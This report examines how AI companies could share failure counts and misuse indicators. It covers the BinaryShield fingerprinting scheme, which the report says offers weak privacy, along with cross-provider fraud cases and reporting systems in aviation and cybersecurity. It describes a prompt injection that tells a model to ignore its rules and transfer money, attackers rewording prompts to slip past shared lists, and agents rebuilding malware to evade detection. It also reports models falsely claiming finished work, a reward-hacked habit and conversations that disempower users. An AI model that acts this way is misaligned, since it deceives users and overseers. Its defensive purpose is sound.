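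Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic has since promised to build tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy, and to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers. A shared system that offered only counts would likewise leave engineers unable to examine the replies behind an alarm.

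An overall failure rate would have been nearly useless for detecting the first fault early. If the wrong servers had doubled the failure rate for 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have risen by less than 1% of its previous value. A company that recorded which kind of server handled each request could compare the two groups' failure rates directly.

Data from the cloud companies would have been more useful than data from rival AI developers. The routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud at its peak, and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. If all three companies had used the same judge, and it had been sensitive enough to detect the fault, the much higher failure rate on Anthropic's own service would have suggested that the problem was in its servers rather than in the model.

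### The unexplained rise in disempowering conversations

In a January 2026 study of disempowerment, Anthropic reported that about one in 1,300 Claude.ai conversations had severe potential to leave users with false beliefs. The rate was about one in 2,100 for severe potential to lead users to hand over moral judgements, and one in 6,000 for severe potential to lead them to act against their own values.

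Anthropic hadn't kept most older conversations, so the researchers checked whether the problem was growing by using more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Part of the rise in disempowering conversations came from a change in use, since conversations on high-risk topics became more common. But the rate also rose within those topics, so the mix of topics can't fully explain it. The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a new model alone would more likely cause a sudden jump. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems. The people who rate conversations may have changed too. For example, as models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer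 complaints about them, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of the sample.

Other companies' data would have helped most here. If ratings data from ChatGPT and Gemini had shown the same rise in the same months, a change in users would have been the most likely explanation. A rise only in Claude's data would have pointed to the new models or to who was rating them. The researchers published their prompts so that other companies could make the comparison.

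Anthropic could also test the new models' role on its own by having old and new models answer the same conversations. This test would not be conclusive, because distorted beliefs often build up over dozens of exchanges and a user might have responded differently to another model. A comparison across companies would include those effects.

### Comparing one company with the rest

Suppose that in one week, after correcting for changes in use, one company sees false claims of finished work rise from 20 to 36 per 100,000 tasks, while each of four others sees a rise from 20 to 30. Something that affected all five probably raised the rate by half, to 30. The first company should look in its own model or product for the cause of the further 20% rise, from 30 to 36.

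| Where the corrected rate rises | What to investigate first |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, although raw rates rise | A change in the mix of uses |
| One product or cloud | The software, settings or servers there |
| One model, wherever people use it | The model |
| Several companies at once | An event in the world, a shared tool or a shared judge |

A rise at several companies (the last row) doesn't prove that users changed. If five companies use the same judge model and its developer updates it, all five rates could jump on the same day. A real event can also affect one company more than the rest. For example, an election would change the questions people ask a general chatbot more than the tasks they give a coding agent.

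Comparisons within a company can also rule out some explanations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models began mentioning goblins so often. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities, and it traced the habit to a training reward that favoured goblin metaphors. Figures from other companies would have tested the internet explanation more directly.

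All these comparisons require separate figures for each company, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

### What to record with each count

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a model's weights (its learned numbers), its safety policies or the systems that run it without changing the address customers send requests to.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how researchers requested a single token, a word or piece of a word, from 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible tokens and looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers what had happened, two replied that they couldn't share details. This kind of tracking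 can reveal when something changed, but not what changed or whether the model became less safe as a result.

Even knowing the exact model version wouldn't explain every change. In spring 2026 some users again complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4 Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly forget its earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

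Each count should therefore come with at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version, with a new code for every update | The name can stay the same when the model changes |
| Surface, meaning the product or interface, and the cloud | The 2025 faults mostly affected Anthropic's own service |
| Instructions and settings, such as reasoning effort | The 2026 changes left the models themselves alone |
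| Tools and sources the model could use | A faulty search tool can look like a faulty model |
| Safeguards in force | A stricter filter can lower the failure rate without improving the model |
| Judge version and sampling method | A new judge can create a rise by itself |
| Number of conversations of each kind | Analysts need it to correct for changes in use |

Xie likewise lists the model, tools, user feedback and refusal policies among the things that can change after release. Companies may not want rivals to know what they changed, but the version code could be a random string. Analysts would then learn only that version A had become version B on a certain date.

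Splitting the counts by every item would defeat the purpose of pooling. If 100 failures are spread over four versions, five surfaces and three sets of tools, the average group contains fewer than two. The noise added to protect privacy could be as large as the count in a group. Companies could instead share counts by version and surface, keep the other details in their own records, and consult them when an alarm goes off.

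## Recognising the same misuse at several companies

Deliberate misuse, unlike accidental failure, can change once a company starts tracking it. People can reword a request, open a new account, move to another provider, or divide a job among several companies' models so that each company sees only a harmless part. To stop them, companies need to recognise the same person, tool or method when it turns up elsewhere, which failure counts don't let them do.

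### How misuse spreads across providers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were AI personas posing as people. The studio used different companies' models for different tasks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Another company's small model suggested replies for real people the studio had hired to make the apps seem genuine, and an image model made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A provider whose model only edited portraits would have had even less reason to be suspicious. Anthropic passed its findings to the other providers.

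People also switch to another model when one refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. A platform for biology researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

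Better safeguards at one company can therefore move misuse to another. Anthropic found that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, had been collecting Claude's answers without permission to train its own models. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable because of its cyber safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes using several models as increasingly common. One group used ChatGPT to research phishing software that it wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had earlier stopped the same actor that Anthropic had just reported, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Anyone who added up the two companies' cases would have counted that actor twice.

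Published cases are a poor guide to how common this is, because they include only what a provider noticed. Anthropic could describe the dating network in detail partly because the studio also used Claude to build the apps. If the studio had used one company's model for the programming and another's for the conversations, perhaps neither company would have understood what the studio was doing.

### BinaryShield, step by step

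Microsoft has the same problem on a smaller scale. It runs several AI services, and privacy rules prevent them from sharing users' prompts with one another. When one service detects an attack, the others may keep receiving it for months. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose in *BinaryShield* that the services exchange fingerprints of suspicious prompts rather than the prompts themselves. They designed the system for services within one company, not for rival companies.

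BinaryShield looks for prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules. Suppose one service flags a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules and transfer $5,000 from John Smith's account:

1. Software replaces personal details with labels such as [PERSON] and [AMOUNT].
2. An embedding model turns the text into numbers, as in Clio. The main tests used 768 of them.
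3. Each number becomes a single bit: 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. For example, 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.44 become 1, 0, 1 and 0.
4. The program flips each bit at random with a fixed probability, about 12% in most tests. This is randomised response, the method described earlier for yes-or-no answers.
5. The service sends the bits to the other services. It can add details that aren't private, such as which tools the model used, though the researchers had no data to test this part.
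6. The other services have made fingerprints of their own logged prompts in the same way. They count how many bits differ, treat a small enough difference as a match, and report only the number of matches.

Fingerprints of unrelated prompts differ in roughly half their bits, or 384 of 768. Two fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 161, because each has its own random flips. A reworded attack falls in between, so the service has to choose how many bits can differ before two fingerprints no longer count as a match. In one test the best limit was 276.

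The researchers had GPT-4o reword real attack prompts and checked whether BinaryShield could still match them to the originals. They compared it with SimHash, an older method that relies on wording rather than meaning. F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of real matches found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | BinaryShield | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with 20 words replaced | 0.99 | 0.96 (SimHash) |
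| F1 with the whole prompt paraphrased | 0.94 | 0.77 (SimHash) |
| Correct match ranked first among 100,000 prompts | 79.2% | 85.3% (embeddings without privacy) |
| Correct match in the top five | 92.9% | 96.5% (embeddings without privacy) |

The third row is the basis for the claim that BinaryShield keeps 93% of the accuracy of the version without privacy protection. BinaryShield is also about 38 times faster to search, because comparing bits takes less work than comparing long decimal numbers.

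Gill and colleagues call this test "enterprise-scale", but its log had only 100,000 entries, and they write that companies' AI services handle billions of queries a day. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points when the log grew from 10,000 entries to 100,000. If it kept falling by that much with each tenfold increase, it would be about 72% for a log of a billion entries, which would still be useful.

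False matches are a bigger worry. In the ranking test, every attack had a real match in the log. A real service usually won't know whether there is one, so it needs a cutoff for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. The F1 scores come from a test that used a cutoff and in which half of the pairs were real matches. BinaryShield found 95% of the real matches, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct, which implies that it also matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, a service that compared one shared fingerprint with a million harmless prompts would get about 80,000 false matches. It would have to set a much stricter cutoff and miss more of the paraphrased attacks.

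### What the random flips protect

The paper describes the random flips as a formal privacy guarantee with a "strong" limit for each fingerprint. The guarantee is strong only for a single bit. In most tests each bit has an ε of 2, but a service publishes all the bits of a prompt together, and the ε values add up:

768 bits × 2 = 1,536

For comparison, Google's system for the Recorder app used an ε of 1. An ε of 1,536 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 10^667, which is no protection. The ε was probably even higher in the test on 100,000 prompts, where the storage used by the fingerprints implies 3,072 bits each and a total ε of 6,144. Gill and colleagues never calculate the total ε.

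Someone who guesses a prompt can check the guess by running it through the same embedding model and comparing the bits with the published fingerprint. A correct guess would differ in about 92 bits and an unrelated text in about 384. Chance typically changes these numbers by only 9 to 14, so the check would show almost certainly whether the guess was right. Any fingerprint that recognises similar texts well will have this weakness to some degree.

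Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. At an ε of 0.1 per bit, BinaryShield never ranked the correct match first, yet the total ε for 3,072 bits would still have been about 307. Noise also gives less protection when a prompt recurs. Someone who collected five fingerprints of the same prompt, each with new random flips, could take a majority vote on every bit and get all but about 11 of the 768 right.

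It is less clear whether anyone could use a fingerprint to recover a prompt they hadn't already guessed. Other researchers have reconstructed sentences from ordinary embeddings. Removing names and keeping only one bit per number should make this harder, but Gill and colleagues did not test such attacks on BinaryShield. Its use of differential privacy does not prove that the fingerprints are hard to read.

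The weakness is easier to accept inside Microsoft, where everyone who receives the fingerprints works under the same rules. Rival companies would need a contract that forbids them from testing guesses, and they should send fingerprints only of prompts that a person has confirmed as attacks. They would also have to use the same embedding model. The test on 100,000 prompts used one from OpenAI, so a rival using that model would have to send its suspicious prompts to OpenAI to make the fingerprints. Companies could avoid this by using an open model that each can run itself, such as ModernBERT, which the researchers tested.

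BinaryShield suits attacks that people copy and reword, such as a popular method for getting round a model's safety rules. Even a perfect version would not have connected the parts of the dating network, because a flirtatious message and a request to edit a portrait share no text.

### Lists of known files and images

Antivirus companies have exchanged signatures of malicious files for decades. The simplest signature is a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Two companies with the same file get the same hash, so they can compare files without sending them. But an attacker can change one character of the program and get a completely different hash, so companies also look for patterns that survive small changes.

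AI makes signatures go out of date faster. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

Online platforms use another kind of hash to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, produces a similar code after someone resizes an image or saves it in a different format. Child-protection organisations keep lists of these codes, and platforms check uploads against them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, runs a shared list of hashes for terrorist images and videos.

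Hash matching suits child abuse images unusually well because they are illegal whoever uploads them. Terrorist videos are harder, since a journalist and a supporter may post the same clip. Prompts present the same problem, because a security researcher and a criminal may use an identical prompt to get round a model's safeguards. A match therefore identifies the text but not the user's intention. Hash matching also detects only material that somebody has already found and added to the list.

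### Automated Indicator Sharing

Cybersecurity has the closest precedent for a general exchange of misuse data. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which members warn one another about attacks. Members can describe a threat in a standard format called STIX and send the description using a protocol called TAXII. A warning might contain what specialists call indicators, such as an internet address, a malicious file's hash or the sender of a phishing email.

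In 2016 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened a free national service, Automated Indicator Sharing, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of the year before. Government agencies and companies could send indicators to CISA and receive everyone else's in close to real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, shows what happened next:

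| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two organisations caused most of the changes in volume. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022 because of security concerns about moving data from its own system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity company that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If that company leaves, the volume could collapse again.

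The inspector general blamed the fall in participants partly on a lack of outreach. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, but half of the participants had already left by 2021, so the pause can't explain most of the decline.

Poor data quality may be a better explanation. In interviews for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), participants said most indicators came with too little context to act on. A member might receive an internet address without learning why it was dangerous or whether the attacker still used it. Some indicators were false alarms, including addresses that CISA later recognised as harmless, and a company that trusted one could block a legitimate service.

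CISA upgraded the system in March 2022, adding fields for context and a score for how well other sources supported an indicator. Participation kept falling the next year, so better software was not enough to bring members back. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback. Only ten gave it, and they found the service useful, but organisations that had left were probably less satisfied.

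Most members also received more than they shared. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) lists the small number of participants who shared indicators as one reason for the poor quality. Smaller organisations could email a report but lacked the staff to convert it into the required format. A system for AI companies should therefore accept reports by ordinary email and have its own staff convert them.

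The number of indicators was a poor measure of success. CISA reported that it rose by more than 162% in 2020, but the inspector general could not verify the increase because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases. Even a correct total would have included duplicates, harmless addresses and attacks that had ended. An AI exchange would do better to count how many warnings led another company to find misuse it had missed.

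### What to send with a warning

A warning that contains only an account name and "cyber, high severity" would repeat the mistakes of Automated Indicator Sharing. The receiving company also needs to know what the person did, when they were last active, how sure the sender is and when the indicator should expire. A case number would let the company ask questions or challenge the match.

Warnings also have to be fast. In one attack that Anthropic investigated, criminals using Claude were stealing an enterprise software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A weekly list would have been useless to other potential victims, though it might still help with slower operations, such as an influence campaign that runs for months.

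Sharing suspects' names quickly increases the danger to innocent people, because it leaves less time to check. Anthropic describes an attacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to log in. The attacker mixed the campaign's requests with the key owners' legitimate traffic. If Anthropic had shared the names on those accounts as suspects, other providers might have banned the victims.

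If providers ban accounts automatically on each other's warnings, one provider's mistake could shut someone out of every major model. Suppose one provider mistakes a security firm's authorised test for a real attack and four others automatically ban the firm. The firm then has to appeal five times, and the four other providers have no conversation of their own to review. A company that finds a match should therefore investigate its own records and ban the account only if it finds misuse there, unless the original provider can show evidence of an immediate danger. Providers that correct a mistake also need a way to withdraw the warning everywhere.

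Shared lists can help attackers too. Someone who obtained a list of BinaryShield fingerprints could make a fingerprint of a planned prompt and reword the prompt until it no longer matched anything on the list. The Russian group's agents did the same with antivirus software. The risk grows with the number of members, and Automated Indicator Sharing was open to both American and foreign companies.

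One solution is to keep the list on a central server and let members submit fingerprints for comparison. The operator could then notice if a member submitted many versions of the same prompt. But the operator would also learn what each member found suspicious, and BinaryShield's weak privacy would make that more revealing than it should be.

Companies can also share different details with different audiences. Anthropic published the dating network's web addresses and app names, which could help anyone who wanted to block it. It did not publish the studio's app store publisher accounts, but gave them directly to Apple and Google, which could remove the apps. This limited what the studio could learn from the report.

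### Which indicators last long enough to share

An indicator is most useful if it is hard for an attacker to change and rarely matches anyone else. Few indicators of AI misuse have both qualities. The lifetimes below are rough estimates based on the published cases.

| Indicator | Probable lifetime | Main source of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, email addresses and payment cards | Days | People whose identities were stolen |
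| Stolen API keys | Until the owner cancels them | The owner's legitimate use |
| Internet addresses and servers | Days to months | Unrelated customers of the same reseller |
| Malware and attack software | Hours to months | Security testers who use the same public tools |
| Prompts and instruction files | Weeks to months | Researchers and legitimate apps with similar text |
| The way an actor organises the work | Months or longer | Any business that automates its work similarly |

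Accounts are the easiest to replace. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. A list of the first group would still have let other providers check, but only for a short time, whether any of their own accounts used the same email addresses or cards.

Internet addresses can mislead because many people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude buy access through resellers. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, an account used to help write a proposal for poxvirus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Matching accounts by address would have correctly identified the reseller but might have linked its other customers to the virus research.

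Servers can be much better evidence of a link when one operator controls them. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency because they all ran on the same infrastructure. The sites supported different political sides in different countries, so their content alone would have suggested they were unrelated.

Fingerprints like BinaryShield's look promising for long instructions, because several influence operations reused files of instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. An attacker could have a model rewrite the files, but BinaryShield did well on paraphrases. A long file that describes an operation's targets and aims is also less likely than a short prompt to match an innocent user's text. This can't be relied on, though, because the dating network's instructions resembled those of legitimate companion apps.

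The way an actor organises their work may be the hardest thing for them to change. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that this organisation now distinguishes the most dangerous actors more than technical skill does. For instance, one AI agent might divide an attack among many other agents and save stolen passwords for the next session. A short code can't reliably capture such a pattern, so an analyst would have to describe it in words. Each company could then build a detector to suit its own logs.

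Stolen API keys are probably the best place to start automatic sharing. In one case, an attacker tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys for several providers. The first provider to notice could have alerted the others, and each could have asked the vendor to cancel its key. Cancelling a key takes minutes and stops the thief from using it. If the warning is wrong, the owner has to replace a safe key, which is much less harmful than losing access to every provider's models.

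## Why companies would or would not contribute, and who could run the system

When a provider warns its rivals about a stolen API key, the rivals avoid a loss, but the provider gains nothing unless they later warn it in return. Most shared safety data has this problem. Airlines largely overcame it by protecting people who report mistakes and giving the data to a third party. Several organisations could play that role for AI companies, but none publicly collects failure counts from ordinary use.

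### What a company gains and loses

The most direct benefit of sharing is a warning that prevents an incident. Incidents can be expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models twice since July, and that it and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Sharing may also make a company more credible. Customers have more reason to believe that its new model fails half as often as the old one if an independent operator calculated the figure.

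A company also has reasons not to contribute. A failure count it shares can leak and embarrass it, or a plaintiff's lawyer can ask for the count in court. Customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule might also object to a judge model reading their conversations for the pool. The company has to pay engineers to build the system and staff to review flags. Contributing also helps its rivals avoid incidents and learn where its model is weak.

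The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that a voluntary exchange shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report, or companies will withhold information. A private channel can reduce some of these fears. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let it send other AI developers sensitive safety research that they wouldn't let it publish.

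### A model with five companies

Suppose five companies are deciding whether to contribute data to a pool. Contributing would cost each company $3 million a year, of which $1 million is for engineers and reviewers and $2 million is the expected cost of embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. Each company's data would save each of the other four $1 million a year by preventing incidents.

A contribution therefore costs a company $3 million and brings the other companies a total of $4 million in benefits. If all five contribute, each gains $4 million, pays $3 million and ends up $1 million ahead. But if anyone can use the data, a company that stays out while the other four contribute gains $4 million and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each company saves $3 million by not contributing, so nobody contributes.

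The table shows how different rules change one company's result, in millions of dollars a year compared with having no pool:

| Rule | Joins, as do the other four | Stays out, the other four join | Joins alone | Stays out, as do the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the data | +1 | +4 | −3 | 0 |
| Only contributors can use the data | +1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Only contributors can use the data, and it stays confidential | +2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
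| Anyone can use the data, but staying out costs $4 million in fines | +1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |

Reciprocity (second row) makes joining worthwhile once the other four companies have joined. It doesn't get the pool started, because the first company to join loses $3 million, and a company that joins three others only breaks even. The companies could solve this by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all five have signed.

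The third row assumes that confidentiality cuts the expected cost of embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers from $2 million to $500,000. A company then has a net gain even if only two others contribute, so the pool is easier to start and can survive if a member leaves. But confidentiality alone doesn't stop free riding. If outsiders could use the data, each company would still save $1.5 million by not contributing.

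A large enough fine for staying out makes joining the better choice for a company, whatever the others do. The fine must be larger if some companies could escape it. If regulators catch only half of the companies that stay out, the fine would have to be $8 million to have the same effect as a $4 million fine that all of them pay. A mandate also can't easily make a company look hard for failures. Several jurisdictions already require companies to report AI incidents, but GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from outside researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI companies' own disclosures.

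Real companies also differ in size. Suppose the largest company finds most problems in its own records, so each of the others' contributions saves it only $250,000. Even under reciprocity, it would pay $3 million to gain $1 million, so it would leave. The pool would then probably collapse, since the remaining four would each pay $3 million for $3 million of benefits. If the largest company's data is worth $2.5 million to each of the others, they could prevent this by paying it $600,000 each, which would leave all five better off than without a pool.

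This is a serious problem for AI because the largest providers have the most useful data and the least need for anyone else's. They may still have a reason to join, because a disaster at a small company could bring strict regulation for the whole industry. The model leaves out this incentive.

### The company that looks hardest reports the most

Suppose two companies' models each make 100 false claims of finished work per million tasks. Company A's monitoring catches 90 of them, and company B's catches 10. If a newspaper ranks companies by reported failures, A will look nine times worse than B. A could most easily improve its ranking by using a judge model that catches fewer false claims.

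Something like this may already affect public opinion of the leading companies. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes a series of disclosures by AI companies after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. A company that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose, and readers could have wrongly taken its silence as evidence that its models were safe.

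An operator could reduce the problem by publishing how well each company detects failures. It could measure this by secretly planting 100 invented failures in each company's logs and counting how many the company reports. If A reports 90 of them and B reports 10, correcting for these detection rates gives 100 real failures per million tasks for both. The operator would have to change the planted failures often so that companies couldn't learn to recognise them.

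The rules on penalties matter as much as the statistics. A company has little reason to look for failures if it faces the same penalty whether it reports them or someone else discovers them. A regulator could reduce the penalty for failures that a company reports promptly and reserve the harshest penalties for concealment. Aviation has used a version of this rule for 50 years.

### How aviation got people to report

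On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, removes the names, and publishes warnings and a searchable database.

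The protection has limits. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot

- reported the event to NASA within ten days,
- broke the rule by accident,
- has had no other violation in the past five years, and
- was not involved in a crime or an accident.

The system has received roughly 2 million reports. Like reports of drug side effects, they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

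The FAA's protection for pilots who report mistakes would be harder to copy for AI. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. AI researchers have no licence and are more likely to fear their employer than the regulator, so a similar system would need to protect staff from dismissal as well as companies from fines.

In 2007 the FAA and the aviation industry started a second system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which is much closer to shared telemetry. Airlines contribute data that aircraft record on routine flights, such as speed, altitude and cockpit warnings, along with crews' safety reports. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. Because the data cover uneventful flights too, analysts can calculate how often problems occur. They have found places where crews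 from several airlines kept getting warnings that they were too close to the ground, and the FAA has changed procedures at some of those places.

ASIAS began with a handful of airlines and grew to more than 40, which operate nearly all commercial airline flights in the United States. Several conditions made it attractive to join:

- Many airlines were already collecting flight data for their own use, under rules that limited how the FAA could use the data for punishment.
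- Members can compare their own rates with the industry's but can't see a named rival's.
- A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which studies to run, and members may use the results only for safety.
- The FAA pays for much of the work.

In terms of the five-company model, ASIAS combines reciprocity with confidentiality and a subsidy. Airlines also gain more from one another's data than AI developers would. Many airlines fly the same types of Boeing and Airbus aircraft into the same airports, so a problem at one airline is likely to affect the others. Most AI developers use their own models. The closest equivalent to a group of airlines is a group of deployers that use the same AI model.

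Even a mature system doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records from roughly the previous three years and counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA could have found this pattern in the same records before the crash.

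### Who could run a system for AI

An operator needs independence from the companies it measures, access to their data, good security, and some power to act on what it finds. Here is how the main candidates stood in early December 2026:

| Candidate | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Running since 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, with no public launch yet | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
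| US information-sharing centre for AI | Proposed in July 2025, with no public launch yet | Security threats |
| Government institutes | Running, mostly through voluntary agreements | Tests of models and information from developers |
| Singapore's reporting pilot | Proposed in October 2026 | Serious incidents and near misses |

**The Frontier Model Forum**, a nonprofit with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), has the best access. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, the methods people use to get round a model's safety rules; threats, such as suspected attackers and signs of their activity; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes this information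 as narrowly scoped. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their monitoring. This restriction should make them less afraid that sharing will help a rival's business.

Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it hasn't published how many warnings members have sent or how many prevented harm. It has also used the exchange to write guidance on prompts that could be used for either research or an attack.

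Members may also be using the Forum against model copying, such as Zhipu's use of Claude's answers. *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms in April 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director confirmed neither detail, but he told Congress that copying makes other threats worse because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the article is right, rivals will share operational data when they have a common enemy and a commercial reason. They have neither when the problem is a model's false claims about its own work.

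The agreement doesn't mention failure rates or the number of conversations behind them. Meserole wants sharing channels to put "signal" ahead of "volume", which is sensible for urgent warnings because too many messages can hide the important one. But calculating a failure rate requires counting the uneventful cases too, so the Forum would need a separate system for telemetry. The Forum is also the least independent candidate, since its members are the companies it would measure.

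**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI** would have a similar weakness. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed such a body privately before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for joint work on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration.

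The companies modeled their planned AI body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law requires most firms to join and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would have neither advantage, and its founders haven't explained how it would enforce its rules. FINRA also collects trading records and searches them for fraud, so a close copy would gather telemetry, but the reported plan covers only standards for tests, incident reports and auditors. Those standards could still help companies agree on what to count.

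**The US sharing centre** has a longer history but has produced less. The July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI version of the ISACs that other industries have. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector. At the time, agencies were still circulating a draft memo and there was no timetable. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

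In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, in which the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work with volunteers from industry. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the program uses AI to help find and fix software flaws in critical infrastructure, so it doesn't monitor how AI models behave. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members including Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange focused on threats involving agents.

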